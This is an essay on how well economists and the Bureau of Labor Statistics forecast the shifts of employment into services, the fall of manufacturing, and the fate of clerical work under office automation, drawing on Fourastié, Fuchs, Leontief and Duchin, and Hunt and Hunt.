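The two explanations may still work together. Fuchs (1980), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Service Employment*, attributed the decline of agriculture mainly to incomes and the later shift from industry to services mainly to productivity. Buera and Kaboski (2009), in *Can Traditional Theories of Structural Change Fit The Data?*, put both mechanisms into an otherwise standard growth model and compared it with American data for 1870 to 2000. The model could not reproduce the steep decline of manufacturing and the rise of services in the later decades. It matched the figures for consumption and output only if people were assumed to be implausibly unwilling to substitute one kind of product for another. The shares of consumption and output also behaved differently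 from the shares of employment, so even a good forecast of what people would buy might not have predicted where they would work.

Other economists are less pessimistic than Buera and Kaboski. *Accounting for the Secular "Decline" of U.S. Manufacturing* (Marquis and Trehan, 2006) found that differences in productivity alone could explain the postwar American record. It estimates that the willingness to substitute between goods and services is close to zero, a value that Buera and Kaboski think implausible. *Growth and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) also defends the standard model as a benchmark that accounts for many of the main facts. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) uses more flexible preferences, estimated for 39 countries, and reproduces the rise and fall of manufacturing. *A Theory of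 Structural Change That Can Fit the Data* (Alder, Boppart and Müller, 2022) takes a similar approach to more than a century of spending in four countries, though Buera and Kaboski found that spending differs from employment. Garcia-Santana, Pijoan-Mas and Villacorta attribute half of the rise and fall in industry's share to investment, which also rises and then falls as countries develop and uses more industrial products than consumption does.

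Economists were still arguing over these models long after manufacturing's share had peaked, so forecasters could hardly have used them to predict when it would peak. Even a forecaster who knew that a peak was coming could not infer its date or level from that alone. Gray and colleagues cite a study of 25 developed countries in which manufacturing's share peaked in all of them, but in years from 1955 to 1982 and at levels from 30.2 percent in Greece to 49.3 percent in West Germany.

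### A falling staffing ratio

An occupation's share of employment can peak even if demand for what its employers sell keeps growing. This happens when a technology lowers the occupation's staffing ratio, its share of an industry's jobs, in one industry after another. The occupation's share of total employment starts to fall once that ratio falls faster than those industries' share of total employment grows. Office automation is the best-known case.

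A labour-saving machine makes an occupation's work cheaper, so employers may order more of it and the occupation's share of employment need not fall. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the example of paralegals, whose numbers rose as software that searches legal documents spread. The share falls if employers' demand for the work is inelastic, or if the machine does the whole job, which is rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operators, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

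Changes inside industries can be large enough to matter for the whole economy. Duernecker (2022) reports that service occupations make up a growing share of workers in the goods sector. Outsourcing cannot be the main reason, since it would have moved these workers out of the sector and lowered their share. Duernecker's explanation is uneven technological change.

### Why the share gives little warning

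The growth rate of an industry's employment share reflects only the difference between growth in demand per person and growth in productivity. A share that grows by 1.5 percent a year could belong to an industry in which demand per person grows by 4.5 percent and productivity by 3 percent, or to one in which demand per person grows by 1.5 percent and productivity does not grow. As demand growth slows, the growth of both shares could fall to 0.6 percent a year. Once demand per person stops growing, the share will level off in the industry with no productivity growth. In the other industry, it will end up shrinking by 3 percent a year, because each worker still produces 3 percent more each year. The two series can be identical until the share in the industry with growing productivity peaks.

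The warning is just as weak when the staffing ratio falls. In another invented example, growth in an occupation's industries would raise its share of employment by 1.5 percent a year, but a new machine halves the number of these workers in every workplace that adopts it.

| Year | Workplaces with the machine (%) | Share without the machine (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
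| 5 | 5 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| 15 | 27 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| 25 | 73 | 14.5 | 9.2 |

In year 10, a forecaster sees that the share has risen from 9.9 to 10.9 percent. Assuming the same rise over the next ten years gives a forecast of 11.9 percent for year 20, when the actual share is 10.1 percent. The only sign of the coming fall in the data is a slight slowdown in growth, which a recession or a survey error could also cause. Most of the machine's effect is still to come, because only one workplace in eight has it.

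### Prices, saturation and adoption

Information from outside the series can separate these cases. For an industry, the most useful comparison is between productivity and the amount people buy. When both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is the elasticity. Bessen finds that this slope flattens in all three industries. A forecaster who had seen it fall from 1.8 to 1.5 to 1.2 in successive decades could have expected it to drop below 1 in the next decade, and the share to fall as a result. This is still an extrapolation, but extrapolating the elasticity can predict a peak in the share.

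Demand is hard to measure. Bessen had to stop estimating demand for textiles in 1995 and for steel in 1982, because by then Americans were buying a lot of foreign cloth and steel in the form of finished clothes and machines. The consumption figures missed these imports, so they fell steeply even though people were still buying clothes. Prices are also a problem, because steel prices stopped following steelworkers' productivity when energy and materials became more expensive in the 1970s.

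Saturation can also be observed more directly, for example in the proportion of households that already own a product. Gray and colleagues build their model on the assumption that "no one needs ten washing machines or cars". A forecaster could have watched for the point at which most car buyers were replacing an old car and few were buying their first. But people find new uses for goods as they get cheaper, as they did for cloth in upholstery, so an industry's share of employment may start to fall later than household ownership would suggest. It may also start to fall earlier if a rival product takes over some of the industry's market, as aluminium may have done to steel in cars and cans from the 1970s.

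For an occupation, the most relevant figures are those on technology adoption. The American household survey first asked about computer use at work in 1984, so earlier forecasts could not use its answers. Forecasters also need to estimate how many fewer workers firms need once they adopt a technology, and early users may be a poor guide to this if they are the firms with the most to gain. In Bessen's data, computers spread through industries that were hiring as well as those that were shedding workers, so forecasters could not have predicted from the number of computers whether employment would rise or fall.

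## Did forecasters foresee the rise of services and the fall of manufacturing?

Economists described the movement of workers into services long before it was complete, and at least one also expected factory work to shrink. They were much worse at predicting the timing and size of these changes. The official US projection of manufacturing jobs for 2010 was 7 million too high.

### Clark, Fourastié and Bell

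The economist Colin Clark wrote in *The Conditions of Economic Progress* (1940) that as countries progress, workers move from farming to manufacturing and from manufacturing to "commerce and services". Fuchs, who quotes the passage, points out that it does not follow from economic theory. Clark had observed a pattern and expected it to continue. The passage contains no percentages or dates, so we can check only its direction. In the United States, the employment share of services did rise, from 44 percent in 1940 to 60 percent in 1978. The move out of manufacturing appeared later. During the 1940s, the combined share of manufacturing, mining, construction, transport and utilities rose from 37 to 42 percent, partly because these industries were recovering from the Depression.

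Jean Fourastié, a French economist from the finance ministry and the state planning commission, published the first edition of *Le grand espoir du XXe siècle* in 1949 (Hohls 2005, *Über die Werkbank zur tertiären Zivilisation*). His 1954 article, *Predicting Economic Changes in Our Time*, explained the method behind the book's forecast. He argued that too many causes act on an economy for anyone to list them all, but that over a century a few outweigh the rest. He thought a forecaster who looks only for those can hope to be right seven, eight or nine times out of ten, to within 20 percent at worst.

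For employment, the two most important causes were technical progress and consumption. Fourastié showed how they work with a rough calculation for American farming. Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers are farmers, as in the eighteenth century, and that output per farmer then rises tenfold. If all 80 stayed, they would produce 800 units of food instead of 80. But people eat only about twice as much, so they need 160 units, which 16 farmers can supply. The other 64 have to find different work. In 1950, the actual share of Americans in agriculture was about 17 percent.

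Fourastié extended this reasoning to every product and sorted products by their technical progress and demand. Primary products, such as potatoes, have had moderate technical progress, and people in rich countries have stopped buying more of them. Secondary products, such as mirrors, have had very fast progress and still have growing demand. Tertiary ones, such as haircuts and teaching, have had little progress, and demand for them shows no sign of running out. Workers move from the first two groups to the third. In a book from the same decade, translated as *The causes of wealth* (1970), Fourastié wrote that the secondary workforce was levelling off and should normally decrease afterwards, because machines would eventually let fewer workers satisfy demand.

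Le Bris and Gray (2023), in *Prédire à la fois les Trente Glorieuses et une stagnation économique*, credit Fourastié's 1949 theory with predicting both the fall of manufacturing and the rise of services. That was an early forecast of a turning point. In the study of 25 developed countries that Gray and colleagues cite, manufacturing's share of employment peaked first in Britain, in 1955.

Fourastié predicted a large shift to services, but its date is unclear. In the 1954 article, he put the tertiary share in the United States at 55 percent and expected the share to approach about 85 percent in all countries with modest birth rates, provided that technical progress and consumers' wants continued as before. The article sets no target year. Scharpf (1986) reads the German edition of Fourastié's main book as forecasting 80 percent by the end of the century, with about 10 percent in each of the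 other two sectors.

The forecast was close for the United States by 2000, when the service-producing sector had 81 percent of wage and salary jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Labor force, macroeconomy, and industry employment for base years*. BLS includes transport, communications and utilities in that sector. Counting farmers and the self-employed, who are excluded from the figure, would lower the percentage a little. Hospers (2003), in *Fourastié's foresight after 50 years*, concluded that the forecast of a service society had largely come true.

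But Fourastié reached this forecast partly through faulty reasoning. Zinn points out in *Fourastie versus Neoklassik* that the theory ruled out much technical progress in the activities that were tertiary after the war, and that Fourastié admitted it would fail if such progress came. The progress came through office computers and through goods that replaced services, as washing machines replaced local laundries. The definitions also exclude counterexamples, because Fourastié moves a service into the secondary group when machines make it much more productive. Some of the 81 percent, for instance in telecommunications, would therefore not count as tertiary by Fourastié's own definition.

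In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the American sociologist Daniel Bell forecast changes in occupations as well as sectors. As Scharpf summarises it, Bell expected a distribution of jobs similar to Fourastié's, with growth above all in health, education, research and government, and expected professional and technical workers to be the largest occupational group by the turn of the century. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Releases 2000-2010 Employment Projections* (2001), professional and related occupations were narrowly the largest group in 2000, with 18.4 percent of American jobs, compared with 17.9 percent for service occupations and 16.4 percent for office and administrative support. The ranking depends on how finely one divides the other groups, since production, construction, repair and transport workers together had 25 percent. Still, Bell was closer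 than BLS, which in 1981 expected professional and technical workers' two-decade lead in growth to narrow.

### An equation for the service share

None of these forecasts gave year-by-year employment shares. Fuchs did so in 1980 by relating the shares to GDP per head, using American data for 12 years between 1870 and 1978. Fuchs counts forestry and fishing as agriculture, and manufacturing, mining, construction, transport, communications and utilities as industry. Services are everything else, including trade, finance and most of government.

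The form of the equations rests on two assumptions. In a country with no income at all, everyone would be a farmer, and as income grows without limit, agriculture's share approaches zero. The service share starts at zero and approaches 100 percent. With G for GDP per head in thousands of 1970 dollars, the fitted American equations are

agriculture's share = exp(−0.787 × G^0.861)

service share = 1 − exp(−0.306 × G^0.633)

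The industrial share is what remains after subtracting the service and agriculture shares. For 1978, G was 5.752, so the service share is 1 − exp(−0.306 × 5.752^0.633), or 60.4 percent. The agriculture equation gives 2.9 percent, which leaves 36.7 percent for the industrial sector. The actual shares were 60 percent for services, 3 percent for agriculture and 36 percent for industry.

A close fit to the data used to estimate the equations proves little, so Fuchs tried them on other countries. Separate equations for 23 or 24 members of the OECD, a group of richer economies, in 1960, 1970 and 1976 had similar coefficients. In a harder test, Fuchs used the equation for differences between countries in 1970 to predict how each country's shares had changed between 1960 and 1976. It worked well for services, with a median error of 2 percentage points compared with a median change of 12 points.

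For the industrial sector, the median change was 5 points and the median error was 6, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have done slightly better. Fuchs argues that many of these countries were near the top of the curve relating industrial share to income, where income makes little difference and recessions and local events determine the outcome. In the American equation, the predicted industrial share stays within about a point of its 41 percent maximum when income is between $2,500 and $4,000 a head.

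### Where the peak comes from

The industrial share is assumed to be zero at zero income, where everyone farms, and to approach zero at very high income, where nearly everyone works in services. It is positive in between, so it must rise and then fall. These assumptions guarantee a peak, and the data determine only the income at which it occurs. Fuchs put that income at about $3,300 a head, which the United States reached shortly before 1950.

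In the United States, agriculture's share of employment fell by 23 points between 1870 and 1920. Services gained only 9 of those points, and the industrial sector gained the other 14. Between 1950 and 1978, services gained 14 points. Agriculture's share was only 12 percent in 1950 and fell by 9 points, so most of the rest of the gain had to come from the industrial sector.

A time trend fitted to the industrial share alone misses its later fall. The share rose from 27 percent in 1870 to 42 percent in 1950, and a straight line through those two points reaches 47 percent in 1978, when the actual figure was 36 percent. Evidence of the coming fall was in the agricultural and service shares, since agriculture's was shrinking toward zero while services' was still growing.

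A forecaster using the same form before 1950 could have predicted that the industrial share would peak, but the date would have been uncertain by decades. Running both curves through only the 1870 and 1920 figures puts the peak at an income of about $4,400, which Americans reached around 1965. That is some fifteen years late, and the predicted maximum of 47 percent is too high. Using the 1870 and 1940 figures instead puts the peak at a little over $3,100, which is almost exactly right. But the Depression was still holding down the industrial share in 1940, so the better estimate is partly luck.

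### Carrying the equation forward

Applying the equation to later years requires GDP per head. Extending Fuchs's 1978 figure by the growth recorded in the national accounts gives about $9,100 for 2000, $9,900 for 2010 and $12,400 for 2024, in 1970 dollars. The table compares the equation's results with the actual shares, in percent.

| Year | GDP per head (1970 dollars) | Industrial share, equation | Industrial share, actual | Service share, equation | Service share, actual |
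|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 810 | 25 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 1920 | 1,907 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 35 |
| 1950 | 3,439 | 41 | 42 | 49 | 46 |
| 1978 | 5,752 | 37 | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| 2000 | 9,100 | 28 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| 2010 | 9,900 | 27 | 19 | 73 | 81 |
| 2024 | 12,400 | 22 | 19 | 78 | 81 |

The actual shares for 2000 and 2010 cover wage and salary jobs outside farming. They come from counts that the Bureau of Labor Statistics converted to its older industry categories, with transport, communications and utilities counted as industry to match Fuchs's definitions. The 2024 figure is rougher. It uses newer categories and adds about 8 million construction jobs and 1.5 million in utilities and communications to the counts for manufacturing, mining and transport.

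The equation got the direction right for both sectors over 46 years but understated the change. Services' share of employment rose 21 percentage points between 1978 and 2010, and the equation accounts for 13 of them. Errors in forecasting income don't explain the gap, because a forecaster in 1980 who assumed that incomes would keep growing as they had since 1950 would have expected about $10,400 per person in 2010, close to the actual figure.

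A straight line predicted the service share about as well as the equation. The share rose from 46 percent in 1950 to 60 percent in 1978, and extending a line through those points gives 71 percent for 2000, 76 for 2010 and 83 for 2024. The line is as accurate as the equation for 2000 and more accurate for the other two years. The equation has the advantage that it cannot produce impossible shares, whereas straight lines through the same two years would have put agriculture's share below zero before 1990. But by 1978 services had been growing for a century and the industrial share had been falling for about 25 years, so the decades after 1980 did not test whether the equation could predict a turning point in the United States.

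Part of the shortfall arose because firms handed cleaning, accounting and similar work to outside contractors, which moved some jobs into services without changing what anyone did. Foreign trade is a more basic problem for the equation, which has no term for it. Fuchs knew that trade could move a country off the curve. West Germany had 55 percent of its workers in the industrial sector in 1970, while the equation for OECD countries gives 47, and Fuchs suggested that growing exports might explain some of the excess. A country that imports more manufactured goods than it exports should have a smaller industrial share than the equation gives.

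### Countries that peaked early

The equation puts the peak in the industrial share at the same income for every country. A planner in a poor country who relied on it would expect the share to keep growing until it peaked at about 41 percent, when income per head reached roughly $20,000 in today's prices.

Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) found that countries that industrialised late are losing factory employment, as a share of the total, before they are rich. Manufacturing's share still rises and then falls as income grows, but the curve is now lower and peaks at much lower incomes. Latin America was hit hardest, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods largely escaped. Rodrik attributes the change to globalisation and labour-saving technology.

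Fuchs's own data contained hints of this. Fuchs noted that Turkey and Greece consistently had much smaller industrial sectors than their incomes implied. In 1970 industry employed 16 percent of Turkey's workers, while the OECD equation gives 28 percent. Fuchs thought the reason might be the many Turks and Greeks working abroad. Fuchs also had the impression that service employment in Latin America had outpaced economic growth, and blamed high factory wages and policies that drew people off the land. Of the 25 countries cited by Gray and colleagues, Greece had the lowest peak and was the last to reach it, in 1982.

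Rodrik's finding is a serious problem for any forecast that uses one country's past to predict another's future. The early industrialisers sold manufactured goods to a world with few competing factories. A country that starts later faces cheap goods from established producers and can buy machines that need fewer workers, so it is in a different position at the same income. Forecasts of the service share are less affected, because workers who leave the land without finding factory jobs mostly move into services anyway, though sooner and often into poorer jobs.

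### What BLS projected for American factories

In the United States, manufacturing's share of employment peaked long before the number of manufacturing jobs did. The number of jobs peaked just before 1980, fell by a little over 10 percent by the mid-1980s, and then stayed in a narrow range until 2001.

BLS projections lagged behind these shifts. Kutscher (1981), in *New economic projections through 1990*, projected that manufacturing jobs would grow by 0.8 to 1.6 percent a year from 1979 to 1990, faster than in the recent past, but the number of jobs fell. BLS then became more pessimistic. Personick (1985), in *A second look at industry output and employment trends through 1995*, expected a larger shift to services than earlier projections had, and Franklin (1993), in *Industry output and employment*, projected that manufacturing jobs would decline from 1992 to 2005.

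The projected decline did not come in the rest of the 1990s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) concluded that manufacturing had reached its trough. In December 2001 it projected that manufacturing would add about 580,000 jobs and return to its 1990 level of 19.0 million by 2010. BLS later put the actual number at 12.0 million. The 1993 projection had looked wrong for most of the period it covered, but by its target year it was right about the direction of change.

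BLS was less wrong about manufacturing's share of employment than about the number of manufacturing jobs. It expected manufacturing to fall from 14.1 to 12.5 percent of wage and salary jobs, about a third of the actual fall to 9.4 percent. It expected the number of manufacturing jobs to recover, but no recovery began.

Part of the error came from overestimating total employment. BLS had assumed 4 percent unemployment in 2010, but the rate was 9.6 percent after the deepest recession since the 1930s. Total wage and salary employment was 127 million, 25 million below the projection. If manufacturing had kept its projected share of that smaller total, it would have had 15.9 million jobs. The weak economy therefore accounts for about 3.1 million of the 7 million missing jobs, and manufacturing's smaller share for the other 3.9 million. The recession can't explain most of manufacturing's decline,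 since the sector had already lost 3.2 million jobs by 2006, more than half of its total loss for the decade.

Extending the past trend would have been slightly more accurate than the BLS projections. Manufacturing employment shrank by 0.3 percent a year in the 1990s, and continuing at that rate gives 17.9 million jobs for 2010, which is still far too many but a million closer than the BLS projection. Across the projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010, the average error of this method was 0.4 percentage points of growth a year smaller than that of BLS, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015). The Energy Information Administration, which forecasts energy use, also did better than BLS and projected falling manufacturing employment in all three rounds. Its average error was 2.2 points a year, compared with 3.2 for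 BLS, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparison of BLS projection errors of nonfarm payroll employment, manufacturing employment* shows. So a forecast of decline was available at the time, but nobody in this comparison foresaw a loss of a third.

By 2007, after six years of heavy losses in manufacturing jobs, BLS had changed its forecast again. Figueroa and Woods (2007), in *Industry output and employment projections to 2016*, projected a decline in those jobs. BLS was still projecting a decline in 2015, when the losses had stopped.

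### Trade or automation?

Many economists explained the decline in manufacturing's share of employment by rising productivity. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises the US Congress, reported that output per worker grew 50 percent faster in manufacturing than in the whole economy between 1960 and 2000. Combined with saturating demand, this growth helps to explain the long fall in manufacturing's share. It explains a sudden collapse poorly, because productivity had been growing quickly for forty years and the number of manufacturing jobs had stayed level for the last fifteen of them.

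In its projection for 2010, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) expected manufacturing output to grow by 3.2 percent a year and employment by 0.3 percent, which implies growth of about 2.8 percent a year in output per job. In the 1990s, output per job had grown by 4.6 percent a year. If BLS had assumed that this pace would continue, the projected output would have required only 16.0 million workers, and BLS would have projected a loss of 2.4 million jobs instead of a small gain. BLS assumed a slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth even though it expected productivity growth in the whole economy to rise from 2.0 to 2.8 percent a year.

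BLS's assumption about productivity growth in manufacturing was reasonable for the factories where most people worked, even though it looks like a mistake. Two industries, computers and electronic components, produced nearly half of the growth in manufacturing output in the 1990s with about 6 percent of the jobs. Their measured output soared because statisticians count a faster computer as more output. Without these two industries, output per job grew by roughly 3 percent a year, close to what BLS assumed for the following decade.

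The causes of the fall in manufacturing employment are disputed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics observed in its 2015 evaluation that manufacturing output had kept growing in line with its long-run trend while employment collapsed, which seems to point to productivity growth as the cause. But if computers inflated the output figures after 2000 as they had before, the rest of manufacturing may have been doing much worse than the total suggests, and the case for automation as the main cause is weaker than it looks. The evaluation attributes the job losses to the offshoring of labour-intensive work, rapid productivity growth and the recession, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Employment fell most steeply in computers, communications and clothing. Clothing was an old, labour-intensive industry, where a sudden leap in automation was unlikely.

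Direct estimates suggest that trade played a large role in the decline of manufacturing jobs but does not explain all of it. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs across the whole economy between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and at local businesses that lost customers. For industrial robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, though robots are only one kind of automation. Neither estimate comes close to explaining all of the 5.9 million jobs that manufacturing alone lost between 2000 and 2010. The Congressional Research Service also judged in *Deindustrialization of the U.S. Economy* that large trade deficits very probably hurt manufacturing, but less than people commonly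 believe.

In projections published on 3 December 2001, eight days before China joined the World Trade Organization, BLS expected the trade deficit to grow by about 8 percent a year and reach $698 billion in 2010, measured in 2005 dollars. The deficit reached $729 billion by 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and shrank to $420 billion in the recession. BLS was therefore roughly right about the size of the deficit, though it came four years early, but badly wrong about manufacturing employment. Its error was about how many factory jobs would be lost for a given deficit, and in which industries. Past data offered little evidence on this because imports on such a scale from a country with wages as low as China's were new.

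## Why did forecasters disagree about clerical work, and who was right?

In the mid-1980s clerical workers were the largest occupational group in the United States, and forecasters disagreed about their future. BLS expected clerical jobs to grow almost as fast as other jobs until 1995. Two university teams expected computers to take over enough office work to reduce the number of clerks. All of them were writing within a few years of the turning point, so their forecasts are a better test of forecasting than those Clark and Fourastié made decades ahead. After ten years, the BLS forecast was more accurate. Clerical work's share of employment did eventually fall about as far as the most pessimistic economy-wide forecast had predicted, but two to three decades late.

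### Thirty years of growth

Clerical workers included secretaries, typists, bookkeepers, file clerks, bank tellers, mail carriers and, at the time, cashiers. Two economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, a research organisation in Michigan, wrote a review of these workers' job prospects for a federal commission, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986). The census had changed its list of occupations every decade, so they first converted the old counts to the 1970 definitions.

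| Census | Clerical workers (millions) | Share of all employment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| 1960 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| 1970 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| 1980 | 19.1 | 19.6 |

The clerical share of employment rose by 3.3 points in the 1960s but by only 1.5 in the 1970s. In the annual household survey, it stopped rising after 1980. The number of clerical workers fell by about 100,000 in 1982, which, as Hunt and Hunt point out, had not happened in the previous quarter of a century. In 1984 the share fell by more than in any earlier year of that survey.

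Each of these signs had another possible explanation. The recession of 1981–82 was the worst since the Second World War, and a recovery normally lowers the clerical share for a while, because factories rehire the production workers they laid off while offices have few people to rehire. People had also wrongly predicted the end of clerical growth before. When the first mainframe computers reached offices in the 1960s, some observers expected mass displacement of clerks, but the decade turned out to be the best ever for clerical work.

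Clerical occupations were moving in opposite directions. The number of stenographers fell from 429,000 in 1950 to 92,000 in 1980 as dictation machines spread, and the number of typists fell by 23 percent in the 1970s alone. Between 1950 and 1980, the number of computer operators rose from 868 to 392,000, and the number of teachers' aides rose from 6,000 to 207,000. Hunt and Hunt noticed that technology explained the shrinking occupations much better than the growing ones, so a forecaster who concentrated on technology would see most of the losses but miss most of the gains.

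### What had driven the growth

Hunt and Hunt split the gain of about 4.1 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982 into three parts. Total employment grew by 21.1 percent, and clerical work would have gained 3.03 million jobs if it had grown at the same rate. Clerical workers were also concentrated in industries that grew faster than average, which added 625,000 jobs. The remaining 466,000 came from rising staffing ratios. Clerical work's share of employment rose from 17.4 to 18.5 percent, with about 0.6 of a percentage point coming from the mix of industries and 0.5 from the ratios.

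The half-point gain from staffing ratios matters most here, because any effect of office machines should appear in those ratios. Much of the gain was probably an effect of the recession. Some 275,000 of the 466,000 jobs came from farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. Factories lay off machinists before bookkeepers, so their clerical ratio rises in a recession even if they hire no clerks.

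The ratio had fallen in finance, the heaviest user of office automation. This eliminated about 138,000 clerical jobs, but the sector's growth added more than six times as many. Ratios had also slipped in utilities, wholesale trade and public administration. Optimists could therefore point to the national figure and pessimists to the finance figure in the same table.

### The forecasts

Using its usual method, BLS projected that clerical jobs would grow by 26.5 percent from 1982 to 1995, against 28.1 percent for all jobs. Hunt and Hunt applied their three-way split to these projections and found that BLS expected falling staffing ratios to remove 588,000 clerical jobs. Clerical work was the only large occupational group whose staffing trend BLS expected to reverse. This was a bold step, though a small one, for an agency so reluctant to project declines, and BLS did not publish its reasons.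 It also expected the number of typists, which had been falling since 1970, to grow by 16 percent. Its next round, for 1984 to 1995, was more pessimistic, with clerical jobs growing by 11 percent against 15 percent for all jobs.

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University took a different route in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* (1984). Their tool was an input-output model, a large table that records how much each industry buys from every other industry, and how much labour of each kind it uses, for each unit it produces. Given a list of what consumers, firms and governments will want, the model works back to the output of every industry and so to the number of workers in every occupation. Leontief and Duchin changed the entries in the table to reflect computers, robots and electronic office equipment. Then they ran four scenarios:

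- no new technology after 1980
- a moderate spread of computers
- a faster spread
- the faster spread again, with demand scaled down until the number of jobs matched the number of people likely to want one

The last of these gave 17.8 million clerical workers in 1995, slightly fewer than in 1982, while total employment grew by 34 percent. The clerical share fell from 16.8 to 12.4 percent. Secretaries declined by 7 percent and office machine operators by 72 percent. Only cashiers grew faster than average.

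Leontief and Duchin's result for secretaries and typists depends mostly on their assumption that a word processor saves 80 percent of typing time, a figure from a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine. They also assumed that 70 percent of typists would have a word processor by 1990, which removes 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of the labour in typing jobs. For secretaries, they assumed that 24 percent typed all day and the rest typed for a fifth of their time, so typing made up about 39 percent of secretarial work and the saving was 0.39 × 0.56, or 22 percent. They also cited a research organisation where word processing had cut labour by 20 percent. With that figure, the savings would have been 14 percent for typists and about 5 percent for secretaries.

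The model's totals are also hard to use because it allowed no productivity growth except from computers, so industries that computers hardly touched needed ever more workers. Farm employment, which had been shrinking for generations, grew by 46 percent in the model. Hunt and Hunt did not think anybody really expected this growth, and Leontief and Duchin presumably did not either, but it inflates total employment and so lowers the clerical share.

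David Roessner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology limited themselves to banking and insurance and looked further ahead, to 2000. Their team of ten drew up a timetable of coming office technologies and had eight experts from each industry correct it over two rounds. They broke clerical jobs into six functions, such as input, processing and communications, and estimated how much time the technology would save on each. They also extended the past growth of the two industries in a straight line to get the amount of work to be done. In banking, the work grew by 82 percent between 1980 and 2000 and technology removed 59 percent of the labour it required:

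clerks needed in 2000 = 2.00 million × (1 − 0.588) = 0.82 million

Banks employed 1.1 million clerks in 1980. The forecast for the two industries together was 2.0 million clerks in 1980, 2.2 million in both 1985 and 1990, and 1.4 million in 2000. As in Fuchs's equation for the industrial share, the assumptions guarantee a peak and the estimates determine only its timing, because the work grows along a straight line while the savings accelerate.

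Roessner's team forecast a steep fall in the 1990s because of two technologies. They expected equipment that reads print and recognises speech to be in wide use by 1992, and artificial intelligence to produce "self-generating" software by 1998.

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University used the simplest method. His 1983 study covered six office industries: banking, credit agencies, securities, insurance, business services and miscellaneous services. He assumed that after the recession they would return to their 1969–79 growth rates, and that clerks' share of their workers would keep falling as it had between 1970 and 1978, from 43 to 40 percent. This gave a share of 37 percent in 1990. The projected number of clerks still rose by a third, from 3.1 to 4.2 million, because he expected the industries to grow so fast. With annual productivity growth half a point higher, it rose to 3.9 million.

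The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), written for two committees of Congress, argued that computers would lower the cost of handling each piece of information, that people would therefore want more information, and that the number of office jobs would depend largely on how these two effects interacted. This would hold whether office employment rose or fell, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but it does identify the quantity the other forecasters were guessing at.

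### The case against the pessimists

Hunt and Hunt thought that Leontief, Duchin and Roessner were badly wrong. They wrote that there was "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They expected clerical jobs to grow at or slightly below the average rate for all jobs over the next decade.

Their main objection was that the pessimists accounted for the effect of new technology on production but not on demand. Leontief and Duchin took their demand figures from the BLS, and Roessner and Drennan extrapolated from past demand. But if machines halve the cost of processing an insurance claim, insurance should get cheaper and people should buy more of it. Offices may also create products that were impossible before. The amount of work would then grow faster than the old trend, and some of the lost jobs would come back.

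The objection is sound but weaker than it looks, because clerks' pay is only part of the price of what an office sells. If clerks account for 30 percent of an insurer's costs, software that halves the clerical work on each policy cuts those costs by 15 percent. If the insurer passes on the whole saving and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, which is high, sales rise by about 28 percent and it needs 64 percent of its former clerks (0.5 × 1.28). To keep them all, it would have to double its sales on a 15 percent price cut, which takes an elasticity above 4. Adding a third to the workload Roessner projected for 2000 brings the forecast for banking back to its 1980 level, but the forecast for insurance reaches only about 760,000 clerks, down from 924,000 in 1980.

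Their doubts about the size of the savings were better founded. Since the late 1960s, real investment per worker had grown about five times as fast in finance and insurance as in the private economy as a whole, yet output per hour in these industries had lagged behind the average. Hunt and Hunt admitted that output in finance is hard to measure. International Data Corporation, a market research firm, estimated that labour savings over five years usually covered no more than half the cost of installing an office system. In a 1983 survey of 1,264 secretaries at larger, information-heavy workplaces, fewer than a quarter had a word processor, a personal computer or an electronic typewriter with a memory at their own desk.

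Hunt and Hunt also expected word processors to create work. Retyping a page had been expensive, so people put up with small mistakes, but once a redraft cost almost nothing they would ask for one more. Leontief and Duchin had considered this and assumed that good management would soon stop it, which Hunt and Hunt did not believe.

They were less careful about technology in the longer run. They dismissed artificial intelligence as something "kicking around research labs since the 1950s" and thought it foolish to forecast occupations 15 or 20 years ahead. Their scepticism about Roessner's dates was reasonable, but they gave no reason to think the technologies would never arrive. Their own argument for growth relied heavily on the past. Because clerical jobs were spread across the whole economy and had grown in every decade, they found it hard to believe that clerical growth could fall far below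 average.

### When did the share peak?

Judging the forecasts requires knowing when clerical work's share of employment peaked, and the sources give dates more than twenty years apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019), summarising a study of occupations since 1860, reports that office work's share rose from 1870 to 1970. In the census figures above, it was still rising in 1980. According to Rosenthal, BLS's count of jobs by occupation, which rests mainly on a survey of employers, shows clerical employment growing by 27 percent between 1980 and 1990 and all employment by 20 percent. On those figures, the share would have peaked in 1990 or later. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a chart of BLS data, puts office workers at nearly one in five workers as late as 2002.

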